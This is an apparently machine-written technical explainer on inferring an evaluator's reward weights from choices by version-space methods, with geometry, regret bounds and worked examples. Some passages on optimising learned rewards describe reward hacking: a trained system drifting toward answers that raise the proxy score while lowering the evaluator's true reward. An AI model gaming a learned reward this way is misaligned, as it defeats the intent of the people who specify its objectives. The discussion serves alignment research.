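# Inferring an Evaluator's Reward Weights from Observed Choices by Version-Space Methods

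## Choices, weights and the set of weights that fit

An evaluator, who may be a person or an AI system, picks the best option from each of several sets. A learner observes these choices and tries to infer the evaluator's reward weights, which determine how much each feature of the options counts. In version-space methods, the learner starts with every weighting that might be true and, after each choice, discards those under which another option would have been better. The remaining weightings make up the version space.

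Researchers have studied the problem for route planners, shopping sites and medical systems. It matters in AI safety because developers use reward models, which are learned functions that score options, to select or train an AI system's behaviour. If inferred weights could provide those scores, a system could pursue what the evaluator wants without anyone having to write it down.

### Why infer a reward at all

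Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect a high score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out that games come with a score but tasks such as answering emails or running a business do not, and that the user often has only an implicit grasp of the objective. They proposed reward modelling, which first learns a reward function from the user's feedback and then trains a system to optimise it.

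Writing the reward function by hand is hard. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng say that for driving, it is difficult to specify exactly how to trade off the different things one wants from a driver. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, report that even experts commonly arrive at reward functions by trial and error. The results still suffer from redundant terms, rankings of behaviour that people disagree with, and reward hacking, where a system scores highly in a way the designer never wanted.

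Learning from choices assumes that judging is easier than specifying. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume a version of this, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where the bare answer gives the judge very little to evaluate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes comparing options as often easier and more reliable than assigning them numbers.

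The best-known use of reward inference from choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow user questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. The usual way to fit the reward model treats choices as noisy and returns a single best estimate. Version-space methods instead assume that choices are made without error and keep every set of weights that fits them all.

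The evaluator need not be human. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers as possible sources of preference labels. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) recounts how Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, reduced the dependence on human labels by using AI feedback guided by explicit principles. The mathematics is the same for any evaluator, but weights inferred from an AI judge's choices describe the AI judge. The choices alone can't show whether those weights also describe the people whose judgement the AI replaces.

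### Menus, features and rewards

In each round t, the evaluator picks one option from a menu X_t. A menu of two is a pairwise comparison. The learner sees each option as a feature vector, a list of d numbers. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a map service, where the menu holds the possible routes between two places and a route's features include its travel time, traffic, number of turns and length. The service has all of these numbers but has to learn how a particular user weighs a few saved minutes against a few extra turns.

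The missing piece is the evaluator's vector of reward weights, w*, with one number for each feature. A reward is linear when the worth of an option x is the inner product of weights and features:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Each feature then contributes in proportion to its own value, regardless of the other features. The rational response assumption is that the evaluator always picks an option from the menu with the highest reward under the evaluator's own weights w*.

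The learner observes only the choice. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares the learner to a medical resident watching an attending physician. The resident sees which treatment the physician picks for each patient, but not the physician's criterion, the value of any treatment, or how much worse the resident's own suggestion was.

An option can also be a whole course of behaviour. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat every policy, a rule that fixes an action for each situation, as one option on a very large menu. A policy's feature vector lists the expected total of each feature over time under that policy, with later amounts counting for less. The same definitions then apply to someone driving a car, who has picked one option from a menu of all the ways to drive it.

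### What a choice implies about the weights

Suppose the evaluator picks x from a menu X. Under rational response no other option x′ has a higher reward, so w*·x ≥ w*·x′. Moving everything to one side gives

w*·(x − x′) ≥ 0 for every x′ in X.

The learner can't observe w*, but it can observe x and x′, so it can test any candidate w against the same inequalities. A candidate that fails one ranks some rejected option above the chosen one, so it cannot be w*. A menu of n options yields n − 1 such tests.

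The geometry is simple. The candidates with w·(x − x′) = 0 form a flat boundary through the origin, a line when there are two features and a plane when there are three. The boundary lies at right angles to the difference x − x′, and the inequality keeps the side towards which that difference points. After t rounds the version space is the region that all the kept sides share:

V_t = { w in V_0 : w·(x_s − x′) ≥ 0 for every x′ in X_s and every round s ≤ t }

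Here V_0 is the learner's initial set of candidates, and x_s is the evaluator's choice in round s. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, define the same set with the signs reversed because their expert minimises a cost. Like Gollapudi and colleagues, they call it the knowledge set. A cut removes every candidate that a newly observed choice contradicts, so the version space can only shrink or stay the same. Cuts never remove the true weights w* as long as the evaluator chooses rationally.

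The version space is also a convex cone, provided V_0 is one. If w passes every test, so does w times any positive number, because scaling doesn't change a sign. If w and v both pass, so does w + v, because two nonnegative numbers have a nonnegative sum. Choices can therefore reveal only the direction of w*, not its length. For example, evaluators with weights (8, 6) and (0.8, 0.6) choose identically from every menu. Shi and Knox therefore fix the length at one, which leaves d − 1 numbers to find.

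Fixing the length also excludes the all-zero vector. Under zero weights every option ties, so any choice counts as optimal and no cut can remove the zero vector. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use this to warn about consistency in general, since a system that optimised the zero reward could do anything and still pass as consistent with the evaluator. The absolute level of the reward cannot be inferred either, because the tests involve only differences between options, and a constant added to the reward of every option on a menu cancels out.

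### An example with two features

In a simple example, an evaluator compares answers. Each answer has two features, accuracy and brevity, both scored from 0 to 1. The evaluator's true weights are (0.8, 0.6), a unit vector at 36.9 degrees from the accuracy axis.

All the learner knows about the weights at the start is that both are nonnegative, so, other things equal, the evaluator never prefers the less accurate answer or the longer one. With the length of the weight vector fixed at one, each weighting corresponds to an angle. At 0 degrees only accuracy counts, at 90 degrees only brevity, and at 45 degrees the two count equally. V_0 is the whole range from 0 to 90 degrees.

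The first menu contains the answers (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6). Under the true weights, the fairly accurate, long answer is worth 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.60 and the short, inaccurate one is worth 0.52, so the evaluator picks (0.6, 0.2). The difference between the chosen and rejected answers is (0.4, −0.4). Weights fit this choice if 0.4w₁ − 0.4w₂ ≥ 0, which means that accuracy counts at least as much as brevity. This rules out every angle above 45 degrees.

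Next the evaluator prefers (0.3, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.2), again by 0.60 to 0.52. The difference is (−0.2, 0.4), so −0.2w₁ + 0.4w₂ ≥ 0, and the weight on brevity must be at least half the weight on accuracy. This rules out every angle below 26.6 degrees, the angle whose tangent is one half.

| Chosen | Rejected | What the choice implies | Angles that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | | both weights nonnegative | 0° to 90° |
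| (0.6, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.6) | w₂ ≤ w₁ | 0° to 45° |
| (0.3, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.2) | w₂ ≥ 0.5 w₁ | 26.6° to 45° |

Two choices have narrowed a 90-degree range to 18.4 degrees. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes the same geometry for robot demonstrations with two features, where the feasible rewards form an angular wedge of the unit disk. It measures the remaining ambiguity as the share of the disk that the wedge covers.

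A choice from a larger menu can narrow the range of possible angles from both sides. If the evaluator had been offered (0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.4) together, it would have chosen (0.5, 0.4), with a reward of 0.64. Rejecting (0.6, 0.2) rules out angles below 26.6 degrees, and rejecting (0.2, 0.6) rules out angles above 56.3 degrees. Other menus rule out no angles because the learner can already predict the choice. For example, every nonnegative weighting picks (0.7, 0.7) over (0.3, 0.4).

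### Counting the cost of wrong guesses

In many uses the learner has to act before it sees the evaluator's choice. The map service recommends a route and only afterwards observes which one the user took. Write x̂_t for the option the learner recommends in round t and x_t for the one the evaluator picks. The regret over T rounds adds up what the recommendations lose:

R_T = w*·(x_1 − x̂_1) + w*·(x_2 − x̂_2) + … + w*·(x_T − x̂_T)

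T is the horizon. No term is negative, since x_t is the best option on its menu. Each term is measured in the evaluator's own reward, so a mistake between two nearly equal options adds almost nothing to the sum.

Suppose that in the example the learner always acts on the middle of its current range. At first that is 45 degrees, where the two answers on the first menu tie. Suppose it breaks the tie wrongly and recommends (0.2, 0.6), which loses 0.08. After the cut the middle is 22.5 degrees, which puts too much weight on accuracy. This weighting scores (0.5, 0.2) at 0.54 and (0.3, 0.6) at 0.51, so the learner recommends (0.5, 0.2) and loses another 0.08. The total regret is 0.16, which the learner can't compute without knowing w*. But both mistakes led to cuts, and the new middle, 35.8 degrees, is only about one degree from the truth. Much of the theory concerns how slowly a learner can make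 R_T grow with T when the menus are as unhelpful as possible.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "version space" predates its use with reward weights. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a method for programs that learn general rules from positive and negative examples. The method keeps a representation of all the rules consistent with the examples so far, rather than revising a single rule, and eliminates those that conflict with each new example. Mitchell discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The procedure above is the same method with weight vectors in place of rules and choices in place of examples.

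Operations researchers arrived at the same inequalities through inverse optimisation, which takes a decision and adjusts the coefficients of an objective until that decision is optimal. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) traces inverse optimisation to Burton and Toint's 1992 work on shortest paths and Ahuja and Orlin's 2001 work on linear programmes.

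In AI this problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. Russell gave an early three-page account in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. With linear rewards, that set is an intersection of half-spaces, the same cone as before.

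Ng and Russell regarded the size of the set as the main difficulty. They used the term "degeneracy" for the fact that a great many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. To pick one, they used heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy is most clearly better than the alternatives. This produces a usable answer, but the heuristic, rather than the evaluator's choices, determines which of the fitting rewards is selected. A version-space method keeps all the weights that fit the observed choices until further choices rule them out.

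### The two assumptions

Everything so far rests on linear features and rational response.

Linearity is less restrictive than it seems because, as Brown and colleagues note, the features themselves can be arbitrarily complex nonlinear functions of the situation. The reward only has to be linear in those features. Shi and Knox recall that Ng and Russell defended linear rewards on similar grounds, and also because they make computation feasible. This defence is fair, but it relies on whoever supplies the features to capture what the evaluator cares about. If the evaluator in the example also cared about politeness, which is not among the features, and polite answers tended to be longer, the learner would infer an oddly low weight on brevity and have no way to represent the real reason.

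Candidates can be eliminated without assuming that the reward is linear. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) describes a human preference as a cut to a space of reward parameters, defined by an inequality that compares the total rewards of two stretches of behaviour under each candidate. Linearity makes the boundaries flat and the surviving region a convex cone, and most of the efficient algorithms and guarantees depend on that shape.

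Rational response is the more fragile assumption. If the evaluator had mistakenly picked (0.5, 0.2) in the second comparison, the learner would have kept the angles from 0 to 26.6 degrees and permanently discarded the true direction, since later cuts never restore anything. A further choice could then eliminate every remaining candidate. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* warns that a version space collapses easily to the empty set. In one respect, that is better than keeping a wrong range such as 0 to 26.6 degrees, because an empty set shows that an assumption has failed and the wrong range does not. Models that give every choice some probability of error avoid this fragility, but under them no choice rules out a candidate with certainty.

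### Recovering weights, predicting choices, supplying a reward

People who infer weights from choices may want the weights themselves, good predictions of what the evaluator would choose, or a reward that another system can safely optimise. In papers and conversations, people easily shift between these goals. The example shows how different the goals can be.

Suppose the learner picks the weighting at 28 degrees, roughly (0.88, 0.47), after the two comparisons. This weighting lies inside the surviving range, so it agrees with both of the evaluator's choices.

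The estimate is a mediocre recovery of the weights, almost nine degrees off. More choices would improve it only if they came from menus on which the remaining candidates disagree, and the learner may never see such a menu. Cai and colleagues argue that w* cannot be recovered at all, because no data can be used to distinguish objectives that induce the same choices.

The same weighting may still predict the evaluator's choices very well. Each informative pair of answers has a tipping angle, the weighting at which the two answers tie. The learner's 28 degrees and the evaluator's 36.9 lead to different picks only when the tipping angle falls between them. If no such pair turns up, the learner never makes another mistake. Abbeel and Ng proved a similar result for learning from demonstrations. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but it finds a policy that performs close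 to the expert under the expert's unknown reward. Amin and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the same task comes back every day and the learner can copy the first demonstration forever without learning anything more about the reward. Knowing the weights, however, is enough to predict choices, because the learner can work out the best option on any menu.

The error in the 28-degree weighting can matter more when a system that writes answers is trained to maximise the resulting score. For example, the evaluator prefers a terse, not very accurate answer, (0.3, 0.9), to a long and accurate one, (0.8, 0.1), by 0.78 to 0.70. The learned weights reverse the order, scoring them 0.69 and 0.75. The two answers tie at 32 degrees, which lies between the learned angle and the evaluator's. If pairs like this were rare on the evaluator's menus, the error would have had little effect on predictions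 of the evaluator's choices. But the system in training produces its own options and moves towards whatever scores highest, so wherever this trade is available it will turn terse answers into long ones, raising the learned score while lowering the evaluator's reward.

Lambert writes that the reward signal in RLHF is at best a proxy objective, which leaves the optimisation prone to overshoot. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that a reward model's scores away from the labelled data are extrapolations, and that the policy trained on them can change which comparisons arise later. For inferred rewards, Amin and colleagues link the danger to degeneracy, where many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. If a learner picks one of them, there is no guarantee that a system acting on it will perform well or safely in a different task.

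## What a fixed record of choices determines

A learner with a fixed record of choices cannot use it to distinguish between the weightings in the version space, because they all fit the record equally well. The wider the version space, the more uncertain the learner is. Some of this uncertainty would remain however many more choices the learner observed. The rest depends on which menus the evaluator happened to face.

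### What choices never reveal

Choices determine neither the length of the weight vector nor any constant added to the reward of every option on a menu, and this constant can differ from menu to menu. An evaluator who enjoys chemistry questions more than tax questions may in effect give every chemistry answer the same bonus. The learner can find out which chemistry answer the evaluator prefers, but not whether the evaluator would rather read a good chemistry answer or a good tax answer, unless the two appear on the same menu.

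An evaluator who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one who never does. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, compare an error-free evaluator with one who follows the Bradley–Terry model, where the probability of picking an option rises smoothly with its lead in reward. The Bradley–Terry evaluator's choice frequencies reveal the size of the gap in reward, which fixes the scale and leaves only an additive constant unknown. Picking one option over another 73 per cent of the time, for example, corresponds to a lead of one unit. The error-free evaluator picks the better option every time, however large or small its lead, so those choices don't reveal the scale. The extra information depends on assuming a particular pattern of errors, and it is wrong if the evaluator errs in some other way.

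A lack of variety in the menus is another way the record can leave the weights undetermined. Suppose every difference x − x′ in the record is at right angles to some direction u. Then w and w + cu pass the same tests for any number c, so the choices give no information about the component of w along u. This happens when a feature never varies within a menu, such as the toll on a map where every route is free. It also happens when two features always change in fixed proportion. If each extra minute of travel always came with one extra kilometre, the choices would depend only on the sum of the two weights.

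An unknown scale or offset never affects which option on a menu is best. These hidden components are more dangerous because they can affect it once someone builds a toll road, or a motorway that is longer but faster.

### Curved menus and menus with corners

Even when the menus vary in every direction, one choice can determine the weights completely or leave them largely undetermined. Suppose the evaluator from the running example, with true weights (0.8, 0.6), could pick any answer in the quarter disc where accuracy² + brevity² is at most 1. The reward is highest where the curved edge is at right angles to the weight vector, which is at the point (0.8, 0.6), so this one choice determines the exact direction of the weights.

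A choice restricts the evaluator's possible reward weights to the normal cone of the chosen option, which is the set of all reward directions for which that option is the best on its menu. This cone is a single ray at a point on a smooth, curved boundary, but much larger at a corner. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves that on a menu with flat sides, the compatible weights form a cone of full dimension exactly when the evaluator has picked a corner. *From Inverse Optimization to Feasibility to ERM* (2024) likewise notes that infinitely many cost vectors may lead to the same observed solution of a linear programme.

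A choice from a finite menu leaves a range of possible weightings, as a choice at a corner does. If the menu has ten answers spaced every 10 degrees along the edge of the quarter disc, from 0 to 90, the evaluator, at 36.9 degrees, picks the answer at 40 degrees. Any weighting between 35 and 45 degrees would have led to the same choice, so the choice leaves a range of 10 degrees. With 91 answers one degree apart, it would leave a range of one degree. A large, well-spread menu therefore comes close to a curved one, but a choice between two or four written answers usually leaves a wide cone of possible weightings.

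One exception is when an evaluator who is indifferent along a whole flat side picks an option in the middle of it, which reveals the direction at right angles to that side. Another comes from prior knowledge. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* shows that restricting the weights in advance can leave a single point even where the choice alone leaves many rays. In the running example, suppose the evaluator had picked (0.5, 0.2) over the equally accurate but shorter (0.5, 0.6). The learner already knows that brevity never counts against an answer, so it must conclude that brevity has no weight.

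### The uncertainty angle

To say how much a version space leaves open, Besbes and colleagues measure the narrowest circular cone that contains it. The half-angle of this cone is the uncertainty angle α, and the direction of its axis is the circumcentre. In symbols, with V for the version space,

α(V) = min over ŵ of the largest angle between ŵ and any w in V,

and the circumcentre is the ŵ that attains the minimum. A circumcentre always exists, and it is unique when α is below 90 degrees. The reason for uniqueness is that if two different directions were equally good, the direction halfway between them would be strictly better.

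With two features, the version space is a wedge, the uncertainty angle α is half its width, and the circumcentre is its middle. The initial uncertainty is larger with more features. If the learner knows only that all d weights are nonnegative, the circumcentre gives every feature equal weight, and the candidates furthest from it put all the weight on one feature. α is then 45 degrees for two features, 55 for three and 72 for ten.

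### How much a wrong guess can lose

Let ŵ be the learner's guess at the true weights w*, with both vectors of length one, and let θ be the angle between them. Suppose no two options on the menu are more than a distance of 1 apart in feature space. The learner recommends x̂, the best option under ŵ, while the evaluator would pick x. The loss is w*·δ, where δ = x − x̂.

The length of δ is at most 1. Also, ŵ·δ is zero or negative, since x̂ scores at least as high as x under the learner's guess. Now split the true weights into a part along the guess and a part at right angles to it:

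w* = cos θ · ŵ + sin θ · u,

where u has length one and is perpendicular to ŵ. Taking the inner product with δ gives

w*·δ = cos θ (ŵ·δ) + sin θ (u·δ) ≤ sin θ.

The first term can't be positive when θ is below 90 degrees, and u·δ can't exceed 1, so a guess at angle θ loses at most sin θ. Besbes and colleagues prove the same bound with a longer argument and show that some menus attain it. The worst menu has two options, which differ by exactly u. They tie under the guess, and a learner that breaks the tie the wrong way loses sin θ. At 90 degrees or more, the loss can reach 1, the most any such menu allows.

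The learner doesn't know θ, but if it guesses the circumcentre, θ is at most α. Its loss on the next menu is therefore at most sin α when α is below 90 degrees. Besbes and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee less for all version spaces with that angle. Their proof takes a version space that is itself a circular cone around an axis e, and a menu of two options whose difference δ has length one and is perpendicular to e. Two candidates on opposite edges of the cone are

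w₁ = cos α · e + sin α · δ and w₂ = cos α · e − sin α · δ.

The two candidate weight vectors rank the options in opposite orders, and the gap between the options is sin α under each. Whatever the learner recommends, it loses sin α under one of the two candidates. This holds even for a learner that never settles on a single weight vector.

For some version spaces with the same angle but a different shape, a learner that looks at the menu first may be able to guarantee less than sin α. But a learner that must commit to one weight vector in advance can't do better than the circumcentre for any shape, because by definition every other guess is at least α away from some surviving candidate.

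In the running example, the guarantee improves with each choice as follows.

| Choices observed | Angles that remain | Circumcentre | α | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0° to 90° | 45° | 45° | 0.71 |
| one | 0° to 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 0.38 |
| two | 26.6° to 45° | 35.8° | 9.2° | 0.16 |

A menu that attains the final worst-case loss of 0.16 contains (0.80, 0.10) and roughly (0.22, 0.91). These two answers are a distance of 1 apart and tie at 35.8 degrees. Recommending the first would lose 0.16 if the true weights were at 45 degrees, and recommending the second would lose 0.16 if they were at 26.6 degrees. The evaluator is at 36.9 degrees, about one degree from the circumcentre, so the most it could lose on any such menu is 0.02, but the learner cannot know this. The 28-degree weighting considered earlier fits both choices just as well as the circumcentre, but it only guarantees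 a loss of at most 0.29, because the true weights could be 17 degrees away, at 45 degrees.

The same calculation shows how much hidden components increase uncertainty and worst-case loss. If politeness is a third feature that never varied within a menu, the version space combines the old wedge with every possible weight on politeness, positive or negative. The uncertainty angle rises to 90 degrees and the worst-case loss to 1. If the learner may assume that politeness never counts against an answer, the angle is about 45 degrees and the worst-case loss is 0.71, the same as before the evaluator made any choice.

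The bound holds wherever the next menu comes from, so it covers menus unlike any in the record, including those a system produces when it optimises the learned reward. But it covers only one menu at a time, and a learner that returns to the circumcentre after every round can keep incurring losses while its version space barely shrinks.

### A centre that is easier to compute

Finding the circumcentre is trivial with two features, but *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) showed that it is hard with many. Even finding the surviving candidate furthest from a given guess means maximising a quadratic function over a polytope. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

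They proposed the incentre instead, the direction in the version space furthest from its boundary. With three features, one can picture the version space as a triangle on the surface of a sphere. The circumcentre is the middle of the smallest circle around the triangle, and the incentre is the middle of the largest circle inside it. In a long, thin triangle the circumcentre may lie on an edge, where its weights score the chosen option and an alternative equally on some observed menu. The incentre always lies strictly inside the version space, provided the version space has an interior.

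Finding the incentre is a convex problem, which standard software can solve when the menus are finite. The learner looks for the shortest vector w that satisfies

w·(x_s − x′) ≥ ‖x_s − x′‖

for every choice x_s in the record and every option x′ that the evaluator rejected. An ordinary version-space test would have zero on the right-hand side. Here the chosen option must win by a margin that grows with the distance between the two options. In the running example the solution is about (5.06, 3.65). Rescaled to length one, it becomes (0.81, 0.59), at 35.8 degrees. This is the same direction as the circumcentre, as it always is for a wedge.

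The circumcentre protects against an adversary who picks the true weights from within the version space. The incentre is the direction that stays consistent with the record under the largest disturbance of the data, since each boundary of the version space comes from a comparison in the record. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues argue that robustness to such disturbances may matter more in practice, and report experiments in which the incentre did better. But a learner that uses the incentre loses the sin α guarantee, because in a long, thin version space the incentre can lie closer to one end, leaving candidates at the other end more than α away.

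### Menus drawn at random

Guarantees for the worst possible menu are often too pessimistic for a map service whose users make much the same trips every week. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026) assume that menus are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and the evaluator always has a unique best option. They ask how often the learner's pick on a new menu will differ from the evaluator's.

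For the incentre, the expected mismatch rate after N observed choices is at most d/(N + 1), where d is the number of features. With ten features, this bound is 10 per cent after 99 choices and 1 per cent after 999. It doesn't depend on the number of options on a menu.

The formula can be derived by computing the incentre from N + 1 menus, the last of which is treated as the fresh menu. The incentre solves a convex problem with d unknowns, so at most d of the menus would change the solution if removed. If the fresh menu is not one of them, the estimate computed without it already satisfies its constraints and so predicts the evaluator's choice correctly. Since the menus arrived in random order, the chance that the fresh menu is among those d is at most d/(N + 1).

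Fatemi and colleagues also give a bound that holds with high probability. With probability at least 1 − β, the mismatch rate after T choices is at most

(2/T) · (d + log(1/β)),

as long as T is large enough for this to be below 1.

Fitting the record is not enough for these results, because options can tie. In an example from Fatemi and colleagues, an option consists of two settings, a₁ and a₂, each between −1 and 1. The evaluator always wants a₁ as high as possible, but wants a₂ low in one situation and high in the other. A learner that puts all its weight on a₁ fits every record this evaluator could produce, because the evaluator's choice is always among the learner's top-scoring options. But the learner scores options that differ only in a₂ equally, so it has learned nothing about that setting. The margin in the incentre's constraints rules out this estimate.

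Every learning method has a mismatch rate of order d/T for some combination of evaluator and menu distribution, so no method can guarantee a rate of lower order. Fatemi and colleagues also construct a single problem that is hard for every method that always picks a corner of the version space. In that problem, each choice confines the weights to a strip, and the estimate lies where the edges of d strips meet. The result has to be restricted to one family of methods because, for any fixed problem, some method happens to guess the true weights.

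They tested the theory on simulated evaluators with 5, 10 and 20 features. Each menu had 15 options, whose features were computed by multiplying 15 fixed vectors by a new random matrix. They used each estimate, based on up to 300 observed choices, to predict the evaluator's picks on 1,000 new menus, and ran the whole experiment ten times. The mismatch between predicted and actual picks fell roughly in proportion to 1/T and was higher with more features. For comparison, the formula above with β = 0.1 gives upper limits of 4.9, 8.2 and 14.9 per cent at 300 choices.

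The incentre had the lowest mismatch in all three settings. A method that needs much less computation came close to the plain estimator that satisfies the tests without a margin. This method repeatedly finds the comparison that its current weights violate most and moves the weights just far enough to correct the violation. After T such steps, the weights may still violate some tests, so the theorem doesn't cover these weights.

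The simulated evaluators were linear and never erred, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about how well people or AI judges fit it. The result also covers only prediction on menus from the same source as the record. If politeness never varies on those menus, the mismatch rate can approach zero while the weight on politeness remains completely unknown and the uncertainty angle stays at 90 degrees.

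### Keeping the whole set of rewards

Some researchers aim to return every reward that fits the record instead of choosing a centre. Drago and colleagues call this the compatible reward set. They study an environment with S states, A actions and H time steps, where the evaluator compares whole courses of behaviour. The reward has a separate number for every combination of state, action and time step, so nothing learned about one combination carries over to another. They want a record that leaves the same set of rewards as asking the evaluator to compare every possible pair of courses would.

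That takes many comparisons. If the learner has to fix its questions in advance and the evaluator never errs, the worst case requires at least

H · SA(SA − 1)/2

of them, which amounts to comparing every state-action pair with every other at each step. With 10 states and 4 actions this is 780 comparisons per time step. Choosing each question in light of earlier answers can lower the count, much as a sorting algorithm avoids comparing everything with everything.

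Drago and colleagues prove that leaving out a single needed comparison can produce the largest possible error. They define the error as the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other set. One missing comparison can leave it unclear which of two courses of behaviour is better. In the worst environment, the whole reward might depend on that, so the error equals the maximum reward.

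This is compatible with Fatemi and colleagues' claim that a few missing observations hardly matter, because they count wrong predictions on typical menus, and a comparison that rarely comes up adds little to that count. Drago and colleagues want a reward that is accurate everywhere, including in situations the system seldom visits, so that they can transfer it to new settings. Their theorem is a worst case over environments, so it doesn't mean that every incomplete record is useless.

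In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues start from a limited number of expert demonstrations and use linear inequalities to describe a set of rewards under which the expert's behaviour is close to optimal. For a fixed environment and enough data, the expert's shortfall under any reward in the set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations. The guarantee compares the expert only with behaviour that the demonstrations cover reasonably well. Pairwise comparisons add further inequalities, with some slack for evaluators who contradict themselves.

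A system that needs a reward to optimise still has to pick one from the set, which always contains bad choices, such as the zero reward and others under which the expert does no better than many alternatives. Kim and colleagues pick the reward that maximises how much better the expert does than some poor policy, such as one that acts at random. In their experiments, a few random trajectories were enough to find a useful reward this way. By convention, the method also assigns a reward of zero to any action that never appears in the demonstrations, although the expert may have avoided that action because it was terrible.

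For other purposes the learner can use the whole set. In the running example, every weighting between 26.6 and 45 degrees prefers the answer (0.9, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.5), so the record determines that ranking. Because the reward is linear, the learner only has to check the two ends of the range. For the terse answer (0.3, 0.9) and the long one (0.8, 0.1), the two ends give different rankings. At 45 degrees the terse answer scores higher, 0.85 to 0.64, and at 26.6 degrees the long one does, 0.76 to 0.67. The 28-degree weighting alone would rank the long answer first and give no sign that the record leaves the ranking open. A learner that keeps the whole set can detect this, and can leave the two answers unranked or ask the evaluator.

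## Learning round by round by cutting the version space

A map service has to recommend a route for every trip while its record of the user's choices is still growing. Each wrong recommendation adds to its regret but also cuts the version space. A good learner chooses its guesses so that a high-regret mistake always removes a large part of that space.

### The protocol

In each round, the learner sees a menu X_t, recommends x̂_t, and then sees the evaluator's choice x_t, but never a reward. Gollapudi and colleagues contrast this with contextual bandits, a standard model of recommendation in which the learner observes the reward of whatever it recommended, perhaps with some noise. Bandit algorithms rely on estimates of that reward, which a learner that sees only the best option cannot form.

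The guarantees below hold even if an adversary picks every menu after watching everything the learner has done, so they also cover menus that drift over time or react to the recommendations. The results for randomly drawn menus do not cover these cases. The guarantees assume that the evaluator always responds rationally. Unless stated otherwise, w* and all options have length at most one, so two options are at most 2 apart and a wrong recommendation loses at most 2.

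*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) calls a learner proper if it commits to a nonzero weight vector ŵ_t before it sees the menu and then recommends the best option under ŵ_t. An improper learner may use the menu and the history in any way. For example, if the menu is a flat-sided region, an improper learner can recommend a compromise in its interior, which is not the best option under any nonzero weights.

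The distinction matters for anyone who wants a reward model, because a proper learner always has a weight vector that can score any option, whereas an improper one may recommend well without ever having such a vector. A proper learner also needs only one optimisation per round. When the options are routes, this is a shortest-path computation, which is fast even with millions of routes.

### Turning recommendations into a cutting game

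Gollapudi and colleagues reduce the problem to a game about a hidden point, w*. In each round, the learner names a point p_t. An opponent who has seen p_t answers with a direction v_t of length one, which must satisfy (w* − p_t)·v_t ≥ 0. The learner then loses

r_t = (w* − p_t)·v_t.

The opponent's answer gives a flat boundary through p_t and the side of it on which w* lies. The loss r_t is the distance from w* to that boundary. The learner never observes this distance, but it can discard every point on the other side.

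A learner that plays this game well can also recommend well. It uses p_t as its guess at the weights and recommends x̂_t, the best option under p_t. (If p_t is zero, it uses some fixed nonzero vector instead.) When the evaluator picks the same option, nothing is lost and the learner skips the round. Otherwise it computes the difference δ_t = x_t − x̂_t, shrinks or stretches it to length one, and treats the result, v_t = δ_t/‖δ_t‖, as the opponent's answer. The proof takes four lines:

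1. p_t·δ_t ≤ 0, because x̂_t is the best option under p_t.
2. w*·δ_t ≥ 0, because x_t is the best option under w*.
3. (w* − p_t)·δ_t ≥ w*·δ_t ≥ 0, by the first two lines, so v_t is a legal answer in the game.
4. w*·δ_t ≤ (w* − p_t)·δ_t = ‖δ_t‖ · r_t ≤ 2r_t, because two options are at most a distance of 2 apart.

The left-hand side of the last line is the regret from one round's recommendation. Summing over all rounds shows that the total regret is at most twice the total loss in the game.

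In the second round of the running example, the learner guessed 22.5 degrees and recommended (0.5, 0.2), while the evaluator picked (0.3, 0.6). The difference is (−0.2, 0.4), with a length of 0.45, and w* lies 0.25 from the boundary through the guess. Line 4 therefore limits the loss to 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.11. The actual loss was 0.08, so the bound has a slack of about 0.03.

The game uses only part of the information in a choice. The evaluator's choice implies w·δ_t ≥ 0, and by line 1 this cut is at least as deep as the one through p_t. The choice also rules out weights that favour any other rejected option over the chosen one. A learner can make all these cuts without weakening the volume arguments below, since they only shrink the version space. However, Gupta and colleagues note that the reduction works even if the evaluator's choice is merely at least as good as the recommendation.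 The regret then compares the learner with the evaluator's actual choice.

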